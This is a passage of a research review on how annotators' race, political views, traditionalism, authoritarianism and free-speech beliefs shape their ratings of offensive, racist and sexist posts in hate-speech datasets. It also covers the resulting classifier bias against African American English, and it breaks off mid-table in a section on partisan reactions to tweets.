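Dataset creators record annotators' race more readily than their racial attitudes, but a racially mixed pool may not cover the range of opinion. The 15-post study found only small differences in ratings by race, and the 571-post study found no difference. Neither study had many Black participants, so these estimates are imprecise.

A study with more evenly sized groups had similar results. In *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, Dolan (2025) describes how Joel Martinez recruited 368 people in the United States, with roughly 100 each who were Black, Latino and white, to rate how racist they found tweets about immigrants on a scale from 1 to 9. The tweets concerned the border wall and the ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries, and ranged from calls for violence to coded political language. Participants rated every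 tweet three times, which let Martinez distinguish real differences of opinion from careless or inconsistent answers. He excluded people whose ratings were unreliable, leaving 306, and then repeated the study with another 301.

White participants rated the tweets as less racist on average than Black and Latino participants did, but people within each racial category disagreed with one another as much as the participants as a whole did. Symbolic racism, social dominance orientation and political ideology each explained part of the disagreement. The tweets were about immigrants, which some participants may not have considered a racial topic, so the relative influence of race and attitudes on ratings could be different for anti-Black text.

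Martinez also found that much of the disagreement was about particular tweets. Two people could have the same average rating and still disagree about which tweets were the most racist. The 15-post study can't detect this kind of disagreement because it averages each person's ratings of the anti-Black posts. Someone who gives a high rating to the remark about Black doctors and a low one to the remark about white history month gets the same score as someone who does the opposite.

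Differences between racial groups' ratings may also depend on a post's topic. In *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that white and non-white annotators rated tweets differently when the tweets dealt heavily with particular racially charged topics. The average difference between the groups therefore depends on which topics a dataset includes. With five posts on five subjects, a small average difference could hide a large one on a single subject.

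## Traditionalism and authoritarianism in ratings of dialect, profanity and sexism

In US studies, conservative and traditional annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than other annotators did, but tended to give higher ratings to swearwords and, less consistently, to posts in African American English (AAE). In a small British study, annotators with authoritarian attitudes labelled more texts as sexist, while those who favour hierarchy between groups labelled fewer.

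### Swearwords aimed at nobody

The five posts with swearwords in Sap and colleagues' 15-post study are about everyday matters. One writer complains that their mosquito bites hurt, another loves how close their girlfriend is to their family, and a third hopes a television character loses a fight. None of the posts insults a real person or group, so anyone who finds them offensive is presumably reacting to the language itself. The researchers predicted that conservatives, traditionalists and people who are strict about correct English would rate these posts as more offensive, because earlier work had linked such views to disapproval of impolite language.

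All three predictions held, though the correlations were weak.

| Annotator trait | Correlation with offensiveness ratings | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | 0.252 | 6.4% |
| Conservative politics | 0.171 | 2.9% |
| Language purism | 0.106 | 1.1% |

The other attitudes had no significant relation to these ratings, not even harm belief, which was one of the best predictors for the anti-Black posts. Annotators therefore seem to have judged the two kinds of post by different standards, rating swearwords by how much they minded impolite language rather than by their views on harm to minorities.

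Traditionalism probably explains most of the political difference in offensiveness ratings. It correlates with conservative politics at 0.531. Controlling for traditionalism, with the same partial correlation used earlier for racist beliefs, reduces the correlation between politics and the ratings from 0.171 to about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 641 people. It also reduces language purism's correlation with the ratings to about 0.04. Controlling for politics instead only reduces traditionalism's correlation with the ratings from 0.252 to about 0.19. A liberal who values obedience and respect for elders would probably react to these posts much as a traditional conservative does.

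Age could explain some of this. Older people may be both more traditional and less used to seeing swearwords in print, and Sap and colleagues suggest that perceptions of vulgarity vary between generations. Their published results can't separate traditional values from age or religion.

The 571-post study doesn't provide a clean replication because many of its 196 posts with swearwords were also anti-Black or in AAE, and the researchers left them out of their main analysis for that reason. Conservatives rated the 196 posts as more racist (coefficient 0.196) and, near-significantly, more offensive (0.134). Traditionalism had no significant relation to either rating. The evidence on swearwords alone comes from five posts.

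### Why ratings of dialect matter

Researchers became interested in how annotators rate African American English (AAE) after finding that classifiers flag it as toxic too often. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced part of this problem to the human labels that classifiers learn from. They used an automatic detector to estimate how likely each tweet in two datasets was to be in AAE. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a dataset of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another of about 100,000. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14), so crowd workers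 seem to have found AAE tweets rude more often than hateful.

The way the tweets were collected may have inflated the first correlation. Collection for the smaller dataset began with a Twitter search for terms from a database of hate speech. AAE tweets found this way probably contain reclaimed slurs and other strong language more often than AAE tweets in general.

Classifiers trained on these labels made more mistakes with AAE. One of them flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English more typical of white users. For the label "abusive" in the larger dataset, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. These error rates assume that the human labels are correct, so if annotators had labelled some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the real error rates were higher.

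The 2019 paper also includes an experiment on whether annotators' assumptions about the writer affect their ratings. Three separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, and each group gave every tweet five ratings. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw an estimate of its dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the writer's likely race. The table shows the percentage of "yes" ratings for AAE tweets, with "maybe" as a separate option.

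| Group | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Told the likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Prompted to consider race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the annotators themselves. Since the tweets were the same in every group, the annotators' idea of who was speaking must have influenced their answers. They may have understood the tweets better or, as Sap and colleagues suggest, been anxious not to seem prejudiced. About 75% of the annotators were white.

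### Which annotators rate AAE higher

In later work on annotators' attitudes, Sap and colleagues expected white people, conservatives, traditionalists, language purists and people with high racist-beliefs scores to give AAE posts higher ratings. The 15-post study gave these predictions very little support. None of the five traits was significantly related to how offensive people found the AAE posts. Racism ratings had a correlation of 0.089 with racist beliefs and 0.076 with conservative politics, and the second correlation was only near-significant.

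Each of these correlations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. As with the anti-Black posts, the researchers didn't apply the Holm correction to associations they had predicted. A correlation of 0.089 in a sample of this size has a p value of about 0.02, which would not be significant if the correction were applied to all ten tests (five traits for each of two ratings).

The 571-post study, which included 270 AAE posts, produced clearer results. The table gives the coefficients after the Holm correction.

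| Annotator trait | Offensiveness ratings | Racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Traditionalism | 0.137 | 0.110 (near-significant) |
| Racist beliefs | 0.133 (near-significant) | not significant |
| Free-speech belief | not significant | 0.217 |

If the researchers entered politics on its original 0-to-1 scale, a slope of 0.206 means that the most conservative annotators rated AAE posts about a fifth of a point higher for racism than the most liberal ones, a small difference on a five-point scale.

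Every post had both conservative and liberal raters, so the two groups rated almost the same posts. It is therefore unlikely that conservatives gave higher ratings just because they saw worse posts.

Vulgar language is a more likely reason why the two studies differ. The researchers kept swearwords out of the AAE posts in the 15-post study, but the AAE posts in the 571-post study could contain swearwords and slurs. The larger sample also deliberately included posts that earlier annotators had labelled toxic. Annotators' politics may make little difference to how they rate AAE unless a post is also vulgar. Five AAE posts are too few to be confident of that, but the finding that conservatives rate AAE as more toxic comes mostly from posts that could contain swearwords or slurs.

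In an exploratory analysis from the 15-post study, participants rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the posts with swearwords (d = 0.19). This difference was significant among white annotators and among liberals, but not among Black annotators or conservatives. The study had fewer Black and conservative participants, so a difference of the same size would have been harder to detect in those groups. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only conservatives associate the dialect with racism.

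### Possible reasons for the higher ratings

Many people who don't speak AAE regard it as bad English, so annotators might rate AAE posts as more toxic because they sound improper. If so, language purism should predict ratings of AAE posts, and it didn't in either study. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the purism questions are mostly about grammar and spelling mistakes, and someone can forgive such mistakes while looking down on a dialect.

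Annotators may instead object to particular words. Some expressions that are mild to AAE speakers sound obscene to other people, as "his ass" does in the example above. An annotator who dislikes impolite language would then rate an AAE post higher for the same reason as a post with ordinary swearwords. This fits the results for traditionalism, which predicted offensiveness ratings of swearwords in one study and of possibly vulgar AAE posts in the other. It would also explain why traditionalism was unrelated to ratings of the AAE posts without swearwords.

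Neither explanation accounts for *racism* ratings. Sap and colleagues suggest that annotators recognise AAE as Black speech, and that some of them call it racist because they think any reference to race is racist, an outlook sociologists call colour-blind racism. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People with high racist-beliefs scores rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist in the 15-post study, but in the 571-post study these scores were not significantly related to racism ratings.

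Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' race didn't predict their ratings of AAE posts. The difference between Black and white participants was small and not significant in the 15-post study (d = 0.14), and it wasn't significant in the 571-post study either. Both studies had few Black participants, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

The method of choosing the posts may also have weakened the results. Both studies identified AAE with an automatic detector that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on 60 million tweets, using each tweet's location and census data on race. The detector looks for words that are common in tweets from areas with many Black residents. In the 15-post study, research assistants checked the candidate posts for vulgar language and offence to minorities, but not for dialect.

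Some of these words have spread into general internet slang, so annotators may not have recognised every selected post as AAE. If they read some of the posts as ordinary slang, their race and their views on correct English would have influenced the ratings less than for unmistakable AAE. In the 2019 paper, the detector's estimates correlated only 0.21 with whether a tweet's author identified as African American, though the correlation could never have been very high because many African Americans don't write in AAE on Twitter.

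### A reclaimed slur

The largest political difference in the 571-post study was for AAE posts containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black Americans have reclaimed and use among themselves without hostility. Conservative annotators rated these posts as significantly more racist, with a coefficient (0.465) more than twice as large as the one for AAE posts overall. The researchers don't report how many posts contained the word, so it's hard to know how much a few unusual posts contributed to this result.

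Annotators could give a high rating here for several reasons. Some may not know that the word has a friendly use. Others may know this but believe that nobody should say it. Others may have assumed that the writer was white, since they saw only the text. Only the first group has misunderstood the word, though all three would give the same rating.

Members of communities that have reclaimed slurs also disagree about them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people to annotate posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed: the n-word, the f-word (a homophobic slur), or the b-word. Each slur had 100 posts, and six people completed the n-word task. Annotators decided, among other things, whether each use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the reporting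 question twice, once assuming that the writer belonged to the community and once assuming that the writer did not.

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it, if the writer is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the writer is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, and all are low. The negative figure for the n-word may partly result from how alpha is calculated, because alpha can fall close to zero when nearly all annotators give the same answer to nearly every post.

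For the n-word and the f-word, annotators were less likely to want a post reported if they assumed that the writer belonged to the community the slur targets. Perspective API receives only the text, so it can't account for who wrote it. For posts containing the n-word, its score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.14 when they assumed the writer was an outsider, and 0.42 when they assumed the writer was Black.

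Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge. One tweet used the b-word and mentioned wanting a "lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another considered nonsense. Chance and colleagues recruited participants through organisations for people in AI research, and some participants spoke English as a second language. The researchers don't claim that their sample represents the wider communities, and a different sample might agree more or less.

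Their results make it less surprising that race didn't predict ratings of AAE posts. If Black annotators disagree strongly with one another, their average may be close to white annotators' average even though many individuals would rate a given post very differently. Black annotators are more likely to know how a word is used, but including them doesn't produce one correct rating. Researchers could test whether conservatives and liberals imagine different writers by repeating the 2019 experiment with equal numbers of each. If the political difference shrank when both groups knew the writer's race, assumptions about the writer would explain part of it.

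### Two routes to prejudice

Sexism is a useful test of how these attitudes work because traditional norms can either lower or raise an annotator's toxicity ratings. An annotator who believes in traditional gender roles may see nothing wrong with a post that tells women to stay at home. The same person may be appalled by a post that calls women whores, since traditional norms also require men to treat women with respect.

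Psychologists distinguish between hostile sexism, which is open contempt for women or resentment of them, and benevolent sexism. A benevolent sexist idealises women and thinks men should protect them, provided they keep to roles such as motherhood. The attitude appears kind but confines women to those roles.

Jiang and colleagues based their choice of attitude scales on John Duckitt's dual-process model of prejudice (2001), which treats right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) as separate sources of prejudice. In this model, people high in RWA tend to see the world as dangerous. They want order and security, and they turn against groups that seem to threaten shared norms. People high in SDO tend to see the world as a competition and want their own group to dominate, so they look down on groups with less status or power. Research has linked RWA with benevolent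 sexism and SDO with hostile sexism.

A person can score high on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) but not on social dominance orientation (SDO), or the reverse. Conservatives tend to score higher on both, so a single left-right scale mixes the two. If RWA raises the number of posts someone labels as sexist and SDO lowers it, conservatives and liberals could have similar averages even though both attitudes strongly affect the labels.

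### Authoritarianism, dominance and labels for sexism

The 43 UK workers in Jiang and colleagues' study relabelled 1,600 posts from two existing datasets, with up to 23 labels per post. The posts came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and from Reddit forums known for misogyny, such as those for "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships). The instructions defined sexism as abuse or negative sentiment directed at women because of their gender. This excluded vulgar posts that weren't about women, and criticism of feminism as a theory.

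The researchers compared annotators with high and low scores on each scale with those who scored in the moderate band. High right-wing authoritarianism predicted more labels of sexism or misogyny (coefficient 2.61), while high social dominance orientation (−1.71) and high hostile neosexism (−1.54) predicted fewer. All three associations remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction (adjusted p = 0.039 for each).

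These coefficients are changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an annotator applies the label. The model's baseline is a woman with moderate scores on all three scales. Her log-odds of labelling a post as sexist are 0.85, which is a probability of e^0.85 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 70%. Adding the coefficients for high scores to 0.85 and converting the result in the same way gives the probabilities below.

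| Woman with typical severity and these scores | Probability of labelling a post as sexist |
|---|---|
| Moderate on all three scales | 70% |
| High RWA only | 97% |
| High SDO only | 30% |
| High hostile neosexism only | 33% |
| High RWA and high SDO | 85% |
| High on all three scales | 55% |

A woman who scores high on all three scales ends up fairly close to the baseline, although each attitude on its own is associated with a large change. A left-right score could therefore hide opposite effects, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it did. They recorded political orientation (seven annotators were on the left, 16 in the centre and 16 on the right) but left it out of their model.

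The researchers suggest that benevolent sexism leads annotators high in RWA to label more posts as sexist. Such people may regard abuse of women as a serious breach of how men should behave. The findings on swearwords suggest a simpler explanation, that these annotators may have objected to crude language. Posts from incel forums and Gab are often vulgar, and an annotator who finds vulgarity offensive might label them as sexist despite the instructions. Comparing vulgar posts that target women with equally vulgar posts that do not would help separate these explanations.

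Annotators high in SDO or hostile neosexism may have labelled fewer posts as sexist because they agreed with the posts. Hostile neosexism has the same problem as the racist-beliefs score, since part of the scale closely resembles the rating task. For example, one item states that many women interpret innocent comments as sexist, and agreeing with it is close to saying that one will label few posts as sexist. The SDO scale doesn't mention women, so its association with fewer labels is harder to dismiss as the same opinion measured twice.

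### How far to trust the sexism results

The estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the RWA coefficient runs from about 0.7 to 4.5, so high RWA could multiply the odds of a sexism label by anything from two to about 90. Some bands contain only a handful of people, so a few unusual annotators could produce effects of this size. None of the three results would be significant under the stricter Holm correction.

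Annotators with *very* high RWA did not label significantly more posts as sexist than those with moderate RWA did (coefficient 0.73). The confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 3.1, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with one as large as the 2.61 found for the high group. This is weak evidence against a link with RWA, but it does mean that the evidence for a link comes only from the high group.

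The near-chance agreement between annotators (alpha = 0.02) is a more serious problem. The model can still detect that some annotators used the label more often than others, but that difference may have little to do with the content of the posts. If one person labels 97% of posts as sexist and another labels 30%, both choosing almost at random, their attitudes could predict their labels even if neither is better at recognising sexism.

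Combining the labels by majority vote didn't solve the problem. The results matched the labels in the original datasets for 70.8% of posts. Labelling every post as not sexist or not misogynistic would have matched 78%, because 1,254 of the 1,600 posts were originally labelled that way. Agreement with the original labels was better than chance, but low (alpha = 0.25).

Some annotators may also have answered the attitude questions carelessly. Jiang and colleagues give the example of one annotator who strongly agreed both that it's great for young people to defy authority and that the country most needs discipline, with everyone following its leaders. The same annotator strongly agreed that society doesn't need stricter laws and that it has to crack down harder on troublemakers.

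Half of the RWA statements are worded in the opposite direction, so contradictory answers cancel out and produce a moderate score. This sensibly stops people from getting a high score by agreeing with everything. But the moderate band, which the researchers used as the comparison group, may then include both people with middling views and people who paid little attention.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), another study of misogyny, gives some support to the idea that attitudes matter. It collected labels from 109 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for 140 tweets addressed to authors, journalists and activists in the US, the UK and Australia who had agreed to take part. An expert in anti-discrimination and media law settled the reference labels with two colleagues, and they counted 50 of the tweets as hate speech. Each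 worker labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into specific types of hate speech.

Workers' political inclination, moral integrity, personality and sexist attitudes significantly affected how often they agreed with the expert labels. Workers' traits also affected how many tweets they tagged as hate speech. Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine workers and concluded that labels depend partly on working conditions, such as how workers interpret the instructions and what the platform expects of them. An attitude scale can't measure these influences, which may be strong on a site where the people who set a task can refuse to pay for work they don't like.

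According to Jiang and colleagues, workers in this study with lower benevolent sexism agreed more with the experts. That could fit their explanation of the RWA result. If benevolent sexists label too many tweets as hateful, they will disagree with the experts about many of the 90 tweets that are not hateful. But they would also disagree with the experts if they missed hateful tweets, for example by failing to recognise contempt for women who reject traditional roles. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, so a better test would count false alarms and missed cases separately for annotators with high and low benevolent sexism.

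## Free-speech beliefs: seeing less offence or tolerating more

In the 15-post study by Sap and colleagues, people who believed more strongly in free speech rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. This is a little odd, because the researchers asked how offensive the posts were, not whether to ban them. Strong believers in free speech may find such posts less offensive than other people do, or they may be just as offended but let their tolerance affect the rating. Most of the research on this question didn't study annotators, and nearly all of it comes from the United States, where the constitution protects most hate speech.

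### Three judgements behind one label

An annotator can judge how offensive a text is, whether it counts as hate speech, and whether anyone should remove it or punish the writer. Suppose two annotators read a post whose writer would rather not have a Black doctor, and both rate it 4 out of 5 for offensiveness. The first would remove it because it demeans Black doctors, but the second would leave it up because she doesn't want platforms deciding which opinions people can express. If their only option is a box marked "toxic", the second annotator might leave it blank because she knows her answer could help train a filter. Anyone reading the labels would then conclude she saw nothing wrong with the post.

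Experiments with students suggest that these judgements often differ. In *Expression at the edge*, Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,065 US college students in June and July 2024, after the campus protests over the war in Gaza. In one experiment, each participant read about a fellow student who kept repeating a statement about Jews or Muslims, despite warnings that some people might find it offensive. Participants decided whether the statement was hate speech and what the university should do, from nothing to expulsion. The table gives approximate results for the mildest and harshest of the five statements.

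| Statement about Jews or Muslims | Called it hate speech | Would suspend or expel the student |
|---|---|---|
| Most are more loyal to Israel (or Islam) than to America | 11% | 17% |
| They are the root of all evil | 90% | 62% |

At least 28% of those who read the harshest statement must have called it hate speech without wanting the student suspended or expelled, though some of them may have wanted a lighter punishment. At least 6% of those who read the mildest statement would have suspended or expelled the student even though they didn't consider it hate speech, perhaps because he had ignored the warnings. Using support for suspension to measure what students see as hate speech would therefore misclassify many of them.

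In another experiment, students read a professor's remark about white, Black, Jewish, Muslim or transgender people. The remark said either that the group plays the victim to get special treatment or that the US would be a better place without the group. Support for suspending or firing the professor was 24 percentage points higher after the second remark than the first, but the share of students who expected physical or psychological harm was only 7 points higher. The researchers reduced each answer to yes or no, so if most students already expected harm from the milder remark, that share could not have risen much.

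Students were 33 points more likely to want the professor suspended or fired for a remark about Black people than for the same remark about white people. The difference was 23 points for Jewish people, 22 for Muslims and 13 for transgender people. Yet students expected similar harm to all four minority groups, so Abramitzky and colleagues conclude that something besides expected harm probably influenced the punishments students wanted.

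### Who values free speech, and who sees harm

Gloria Cowan and Désirée Khatchadourian (2003) found that people who valued free speech more tended to be "separate knowers", who keep their own feelings out of it when they analyse an argument. This habit partly explained why men valued free speech more than women did. Differences in empathy helped explain why women saw more harm in hate speech than men did. Downs (2006) summarises these findings in *Predictors of the importance of freedom of speech*, a master's thesis that Cowan supervised.

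For the thesis, Downs surveyed 155 psychology students (99 women and 56 men) at a Californian university. The table shows how some of their traits correlated with the importance they placed on free speech and the harm they saw in hate speech.

| Trait | Importance of free speech | Harm of hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism (relying on oneself) | 0.26 | not significant |
| Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) | −0.24 | not significant |
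| Liberal politics | not significant | 0.26 |
| Women compared with men | −0.24 | 0.35 |

The two attitudes correlated at only −0.41, so they weren't simply opposites. Downs and Cowan's later article, *Predicting the Importance of Freedom of Speech* (2012), reports that "intellect", which the thesis measured with questions about imagination and interest in ideas, was positively related to both attitudes. In the thesis, neither intellect nor separate knowing was significantly related to free-speech belief in the full sample, so the findings about them are less secure than the gender difference and the link with RWA, which appear in both the thesis and the article.

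Liberal students in 2006 saw more harm in hate speech than conservative students did, but the two groups valued free speech about equally (r = 0.03). Among Sap and colleagues' participants in 2021, conservatives valued it considerably more than liberals did (r = 0.49). The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the 2021 participants were recruited for their contrasting politics and answered different questions, but a real change is still plausible. Abramitzky and colleagues cite research showing that conservatives, once more likely to favour restrictions on speech against the Vietnam War, have become stronger defenders of unrestricted expression, while educated liberals have become more willing to accept restrictions that protect minorities. If so, the link between free-speech scores and politics may depend on when they are measured.

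The scales in Downs's thesis also mix perceptions of harm with opinions about policy. Most of the 16 free-speech items are about law and censorship, but one is the proverb that words will never hurt you, and another is that speech alone is harmless compared with action. Someone who agrees with these two because they see less harm in speech gets a higher free-speech score, whatever they think about censorship. Conversely, the harm scale includes an opinion about policy, that suppressing racist speech is justified. Some of the −0.41 correlation probably comes from this overlap. Sap and colleagues used different items, which may overlap more or less than these do.

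According to Downs, an experiment by Cowan and colleagues confirmed that reminding people of one value can change their answers. Participants reminded of equal protection became more concerned about the harm of hate speech, while those reminded of free speech became more supportive of free speech.

### Principle or justification

People may defend racist speech because they believe nobody should be punished for expressing an opinion. If so, they should defend insults to other targets just as readily. Or they may share the speaker's prejudice and appeal to free speech because it sounds more respectable than agreeing with the insult. In that case, racial prejudice should predict free-speech defences of racist remarks but have little or no relation to defences of comparable remarks that aren't about race.

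White and Crandall tested these explanations in *Freedom of Racist Speech* (2017), which reports eight studies with a total of 1,624 US-based online participants. The first took place days after the University of Oklahoma punished fraternity members for singing a racist song. Among its 176 participants, those more prejudiced against Black people agreed more strongly that the punishments violated free speech (r = 0.47). Prejudice still predicted this view after the researchers controlled for gender, politics and social dominance orientation, whereas politics did not.

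The researchers measured prejudice partly with a symbolic racism scale, which may also measure conservatism. But they also asked participants how warmly they felt towards Black people, a question with no policy content. Coldness correlated at 0.37 with the free-speech defence, so the link between prejudice and the defence can't be due only to conservative opinions in the symbolic racism items.

Three later experiments compared a story about someone fired for anti-Black remarks with a control story. The table shows how much agreement with the free-speech items rose with each standard-deviation increase in prejudice.

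| Control story | After the anti-Black story | After the control story |
|---|---|---|
| A man is fired for insulting the police | 0.93 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Macarons are replacing cupcakes | 0.72 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| A man is fired for insulting his bosses and coworkers | 0.97 | 0.31 |

Across the studies, the correlation between prejudice and the free-speech defence averaged 0.43 for anti-Black speech and 0.09 in the control conditions. This suggests that people used the defence more to justify prejudice than to uphold a principle. White, Crandall and Davis (2022) later wrote that the correlation was absent after a variety of control stories. That slightly overstates the evidence, because it was significant in the coworker experiment.

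The coworker experiment is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, because the insults were the same in both stories and only the target changed. In the other comparisons, the insults to the police included calling them racists, which may have particularly annoyed prejudiced participants, and the macaron story involved no offensive speech. In the coworker experiment, the slope fell by about two-thirds when the insults weren't about race. Prejudiced participants may therefore have had a slight general tendency to defend offensive speech and a much stronger one to defend racist speech.

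People with little prejudice were also selective, seeing a greater violation of free speech when an employer fired someone for insulting the police or coworkers than for insulting Black people. White and Crandall hadn't predicted this, but they suggest that such people avoid the free-speech argument because they know it can make racism seem normal. They also warn that the choice of control story affects whether the difference appears mainly among people with high or low prejudice, so it's hard to say which group is less consistent.

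Inconsistent views on free speech can be sincere. Eftedal (2021) distinguishes between people who openly want different rules for different content and people who want one rule for everybody, and favours the second as an explanation for findings of this kind. Someone might endorse a universal rule but have only the latest example in mind, so they may think speech deserves broad protection after reading about an insult they consider trivial, but not after reading about a vicious one.

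Prejudiced participants may also have thought that the anti-Black remarks were mild or even true, and that firing someone for them was therefore unfair. This possibility matters more for annotation. These participants would then be applying the same standard to every case, that punishments should fit the offence, but seeing this offence as less serious. White and Crandall asked whether the punishment violated free speech, not how offensive participants found the remarks, so the experiments can't distinguish this from a deliberate defence of speech that participants knew was offensive.

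Three of the researchers' experiments found no support for the idea that people defend racist speech to protect their self-image. In another, participants who wrote about a time when they couldn't express their opinions endorsed free speech more than those who wrote about their daily routine (d = 0.39). In the coworker experiment, more prejudiced participants also felt less free to express themselves after reading the anti-Black story, and this partly accounted for their stronger free-speech defence. White, quoted by Medical Xpress (2017), called it "irresponsible" to say that everyone who makes the free-speech argument is prejudiced. A correlation of 0.43 leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained.

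### The same priorities but different thresholds

If Republicans mainly used free speech as cover for prejudice, they should be especially reluctant to remove posts that attack minorities. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 3,357 Americans in December 2023, using quotas to match the population. Each participant saw descriptions of four sets of social media posts and decided whether they would remove the posts or deactivate the account if they ran the platform. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack (Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people), the writer's party and position in society, and the severity of the language, which ranged from criticism to incitement.

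Participants removed 60.4% of the posts attacking Black people, 58.6% of those attacking Jews, 54.8% of those attacking Palestinians and 54.6% of those attacking white people. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to act against posts attacking Black people and Jews than those attacking white people, and both were stricter when the language was more severe. The writer's party made no significant difference. The main disagreement about targets was that Democrats, but not Republicans, were more likely to act against posts attacking Palestinians than those attacking white people.

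The parties differed more in how much they would censor. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 points more likely than Republicans to remove posts or deactivate accounts, including when the posts attacked white people. The gap was smallest for deactivating accounts over mere criticism (4.1 points) and largest for removing dehumanising posts (24.9 points). The researchers told participants how severe the language was, so the largest gap is unlikely to come from a failure to notice dehumanising content. It looks more like a difference in tolerance, though Republicans and Democrats may have imagined different posts from the same description.

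Solomon and colleagues conclude that Republicans' support for free speech is relatively principled rather than selective. This doesn't contradict White and Crandall's results, because a party average can hide differences between more and less prejudiced members. Republicans could be less willing to remove posts of any kind, while prejudiced people in either party are especially unwilling to remove posts that attack Black people.

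The two parties also misjudged each other. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people, Jews or Palestinians, and overestimated how often they would remove posts attacking white people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking white people or Jews. Such mistakes could affect annotation when the question is whether a post might offend *anyone*, since annotators then have to guess how other people would react. Liberals and conservatives might answer differently partly because they have different ideas about each other.

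The student experiments test more directly whether people can see harm in speech and still tolerate it. Abramitzky and colleagues asked students whether rules about offensive speech should take the target's identity into account. About a third, whom the researchers call universalists, said no. Universalists expected more harm from remarks about Black, Jewish or Muslim people than from the same remarks about white people. Yet they were no more likely to want a professor suspended or fired for a remark about Muslims than for one about white people.

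Universalists didn't apply the principle perfectly. They were 22 points more likely to punish a remark about Black people than one about white people, and 11 points more likely to punish one about Jews. Right-wing universalists were less willing to punish remarks about Muslims or transgender people than remarks about white people, while left-wing universalists gave minorities more protection. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses, but in a preregistered follow-up with American adults, the distinction between universalists and others again predicted support for restrictions and was again weakened by ideology.

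### What a free-speech score can explain in an offensiveness rating

If free-speech belief only made people tolerate more offence, it would predict their decisions about removal but not their offensiveness ratings. Sap and colleagues' 15-post study found that it was also related to offensiveness ratings, though much of this relation overlaps with racial attitudes. Controlling for racist-beliefs scores reduces the correlation between free-speech belief and offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts from −0.394 to about −0.14, or 2% of the variation. The remaining correlation may arise because tolerance affects the ratings, because people who value free speech more see less harm in words, or because the five racist-beliefs questions missed some racial attitudes.

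Strong believers in free speech don't seem generally reluctant to criticise posts. In the 571-post study, they rated posts in AAE as *more* racist than other participants did, whereas a general reluctance should have lowered their ratings.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same annotators equally harsh posts about several groups and asking how offensive each post is, whether it is hate speech and whether they would remove it. If strong believers in free speech were as offended as everyone else but removed fewer posts whatever the target, tolerance would be the best explanation. If they gave lower offensiveness ratings only to posts about groups they dislike, their free-speech scores would mostly reflect prejudice.

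A free-speech score may also fail to predict the removal decisions it seems best suited to predict. In Abramitzky and colleagues' survey, 75% of universalists said that protecting free speech on campus was very important, as did 74% of the students who wanted rules to consider the target's identity. Yet the two groups disagreed about when a remark about a minority deserved punishment.

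## Who or what is attacked: ratings of text about political and social groups

American liberals rate anti-Black posts as more offensive than conservatives do. This may be because liberals are stricter about attacks on anybody, or because each side reacts more strongly to attacks on people it sympathises with. Comparing ratings of attacks on several groups, rather than just one, can help separate these explanations.

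Liberals could be stricter overall while each side is also stricter about attacks on itself. Suppose liberals rate every attack 6 points higher than conservatives do on a 100-point scale, and each side adds 4 points out of loyalty when its own side is attacked. Liberals will rate attacks on liberals 10 points higher than conservatives do, and attacks on conservatives 2 points higher. The average of the two gaps (6) is how much stricter liberals are overall, and half the difference between them (4) is the effect of loyalty. If loyalty added 10 points instead, the gaps would be 16 and −4. The two sides would then seem to react in opposite ways, although liberals would still be stricter overall. This calculation assumes that both sides add the same amount and that the attacks are otherwise alike.

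### The same tweets with a different target

*A Tale of Two Tweets* (Dawson, Williams and Wilson, 2023) came close to this comparison in three experiments with a total of 2,296 Americans. Participants read about Mike Davis, a fictional soccer player whose offensive old tweets had resurfaced. Some saw derogatory tweets about Black people, and others saw the same tweets with "white" in place of "black". They then said whether people should still judge Davis for the tweets, whether his employer should punish him, and whether he should apologise or resign. The table gives average answers on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers are harsher.

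| Experiment | Conservatives, anti-Black tweets | Conservatives, anti-white tweets | Liberals, anti-Black tweets | Liberals, anti-white tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.93 | 4.37 | 4.50 | 3.79 |
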